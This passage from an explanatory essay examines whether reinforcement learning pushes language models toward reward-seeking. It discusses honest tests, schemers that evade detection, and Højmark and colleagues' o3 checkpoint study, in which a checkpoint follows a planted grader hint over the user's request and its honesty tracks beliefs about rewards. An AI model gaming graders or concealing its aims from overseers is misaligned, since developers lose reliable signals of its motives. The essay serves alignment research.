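A kludge resembles the specialised solutions in the earlier experiments. It does well where its drives match the situation but has no fallback elsewhere. Reward-seeking is general in that it applies to any task with a grader. A reward-seeking agent still pursues reward on new tasks, but it serves the user's purpose only to the extent that the grader rewards doing so.

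Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a later essay, argues that developers would probably notice a reward-seeker before it became dangerous. They could run an "honest test", which truthfully offers the model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker that believes the offer should accept, even though this would expose it, whereas an influence-seeker should refuse in order to stay in use.

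If developers then train the model until it passes the test, they may teach a reward-seeker to distrust such offers, or replace it with an influence-seeker or a schemer that is harder to detect. Longer training could therefore make the model's underlying motivation worse even if it improves every test score. Redwood Research also expects the risk from a reward-seeker to depend on how far ahead it looks. A model that cares only about its score on one short task has little time to seize control of anything, but one that treats its whole deployment as a single task has much more time.

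Prolonged training might also turn schemers into reward-seekers. A schemer pursues reward only because this serves its long-term goal, so it has to keep checking that pursuing reward still does so. If it always does in training, the check never affects the model's actions and may gradually disappear. The model would then pursue reward for its own sake. Langosco and colleagues saw something loosely similar in a maze where an agent earned reward by opening chests and needed a key for each one. In training, chests outnumbered keys. When the researchers made keys outnumber chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it had no use for the extra keys.

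### Does reward-seeking simplify the model enough?

The main argument for expecting reward-seeking rather than a kludge is that one motivation can replace many. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that reward-seeking may therefore take fewer parameters to represent, and that training would strengthen it on every task instead of only a few.

But a reward-seeking model still needs the skills to do each task. In a comment on *Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay on how reward-seeking might emerge, one reader objects that training should not favour reward-seeking if it merely relies on skills the model has already learned. The model would have to do extra reasoning about reward for little gain, so it would do better to improve those skills.

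An example using description length illustrates the objection. Suppose each narrow drive takes 20 bits to describe and a general motivation to seek reward takes 1,000. Both kinds of model need the same skills, so only their motivations affect which description is shorter. Reward-seeking is then shorter only if training includes more than 50 kinds of reward. If a reward-seeking model also needs 15 bits for each kind of reward to work out how the grader scores answers, the saving per kind falls to 5 bits and the threshold rises to 200. These numbers are invented, but they show that the saving can be much smaller than the number of tasks suggests.

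Mallen and Shlegeris accept that a kludge may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward. A kludge is also faster, because it doesn't have to reason about the grader before acting. But a pretrained model has read a great deal about tests, grades and rewards, so reward-seeking may take few extra bits to encode. Nobody has measured the extra reasoning time or the extra bits that reward-seeking needs in a language model.

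### Why diverse training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* turns the question into a small mathematical model. In environment $i$, a language model reasons about reward with probability $p_i$. Its average reward is $s_i$ when it does so and $l_i$ when it relies on skills specific to that environment. Overall, it earns

$$J_i = p_i\,s_i + (1-p_i)\,l_i$$

Reasoning about reward more often helps only if $s_i$ is larger than $l_i$. The toy model controls $p_i$ through a parameter $z_i$ on an S-shaped curve, so the effect of $z_i$ on reward is

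$$\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial z_i} = p_i(1-p_i)(s_i-l_i)$$

Suppose reasoning about reward brings an advantage of 0.4. The formula gives 0.0004 if the model does this once in a thousand attempts and 0.1, or 250 times as much, if it does it half the time. A rare habit therefore grows very slowly at first. Meanwhile, the ordinary skill gets almost all the practice and may catch up. If it does, the advantage disappears and further training in that environment no longer favours reward-seeking.

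Training in many environments can change the result because what the model learns in one affects the others. Suppose each of 100 other environments contributes a tenth as much to reward-seeking in a given environment as that environment does itself. Reward-seeking then grows 11 times as fast, while ordinary skills that work in only one environment get no such help. Above a critical number of environments, reward-seeking becomes dominant before the ordinary skills catch up. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the higher this number is, roughly following a power law. In simulations with less uniform environments, diversity had the same effect as long as reward-seeking had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the ordinary skills.

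These arguments and simulations show what follows from their assumptions, but not how language models behave. *Physics of RL* describes several of the assumptions as unrealistic, including that every attempt either involves reward-seeking or doesn't, and that practice without reward-seeking never helps the model when it does reason about reward. If reward-seeking has no initial advantage and is no quicker to learn, as the earlier objection suggests, adding environments won't necessarily favour it.

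Training on more tasks kept the regression networks on ridge regression, which was both the general solution and the one the researchers wanted. If the toy model is right, training in more reinforcement learning environments could likewise keep a model from settling into a kludge, but the general motivation it learns instead may be reward-seeking rather than the intended goal.

Placing the coin randomly worked in CoinRun because it created levels where running right and getting the coin earned different rewards. Training on 100,000 levels hadn't done this, since the coin was always on the right. Developers can't use the same method to make reward-seeking earn less than the intended motivation. Whatever they reward, a reward-seeking model that correctly works out what it is will do it, so the intended motivation can at best earn the same amount. This makes the accuracy of the reward important,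 but even a perfect reward would not distinguish a model that shares the developers' aims from one that only wants a high score.

### Evidence from a language model

Some experimental evidence suggests that reward-seeking grows during reinforcement learning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed only to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the prompt asked a late checkpoint to name a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the checkpoint answered 4.

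For a more systematic test, they fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then measured how much more often the first copy used list comprehensions. If the first copy used them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points in favour of the grader. A model that followed the developer would produce a negative gap.

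The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer, the gap between those two stayed small. The same method gave a more worrying result in a test of honesty, where the model had to break a promise to finish a coding task. The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more than the early checkpoint's on what the model believed the grader rewarded. OpenAI also reports that explicit reasoning about reward became more common during this kind of training.

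Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. An open model that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. On short Python tasks, models trained to please the user, the grader or the developer each showed the largest gap in favour of the authority they were trained to please.

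The experiment measures whether a model's beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour, which is what Højmark and colleagues mean by reward-seeking. It does not show whether the model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, so it can't distinguish the reward-seeker in the table from a schemer. It also does not show whether the length of training or the variety of tasks caused the growth, because the researchers did not vary the two separately.

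*Physics of RL* proposes experiments that could test the effect of variety in training environments. Researchers would fine-tune a language model so that reasoning about reward gives it a known advantage in a set of environments. They would then train some copies in single environments and others in increasingly large groups of environments. If the toy model is right, copies trained in larger groups should become reward-seekers even if they start with a weaker tendency to seek reward.
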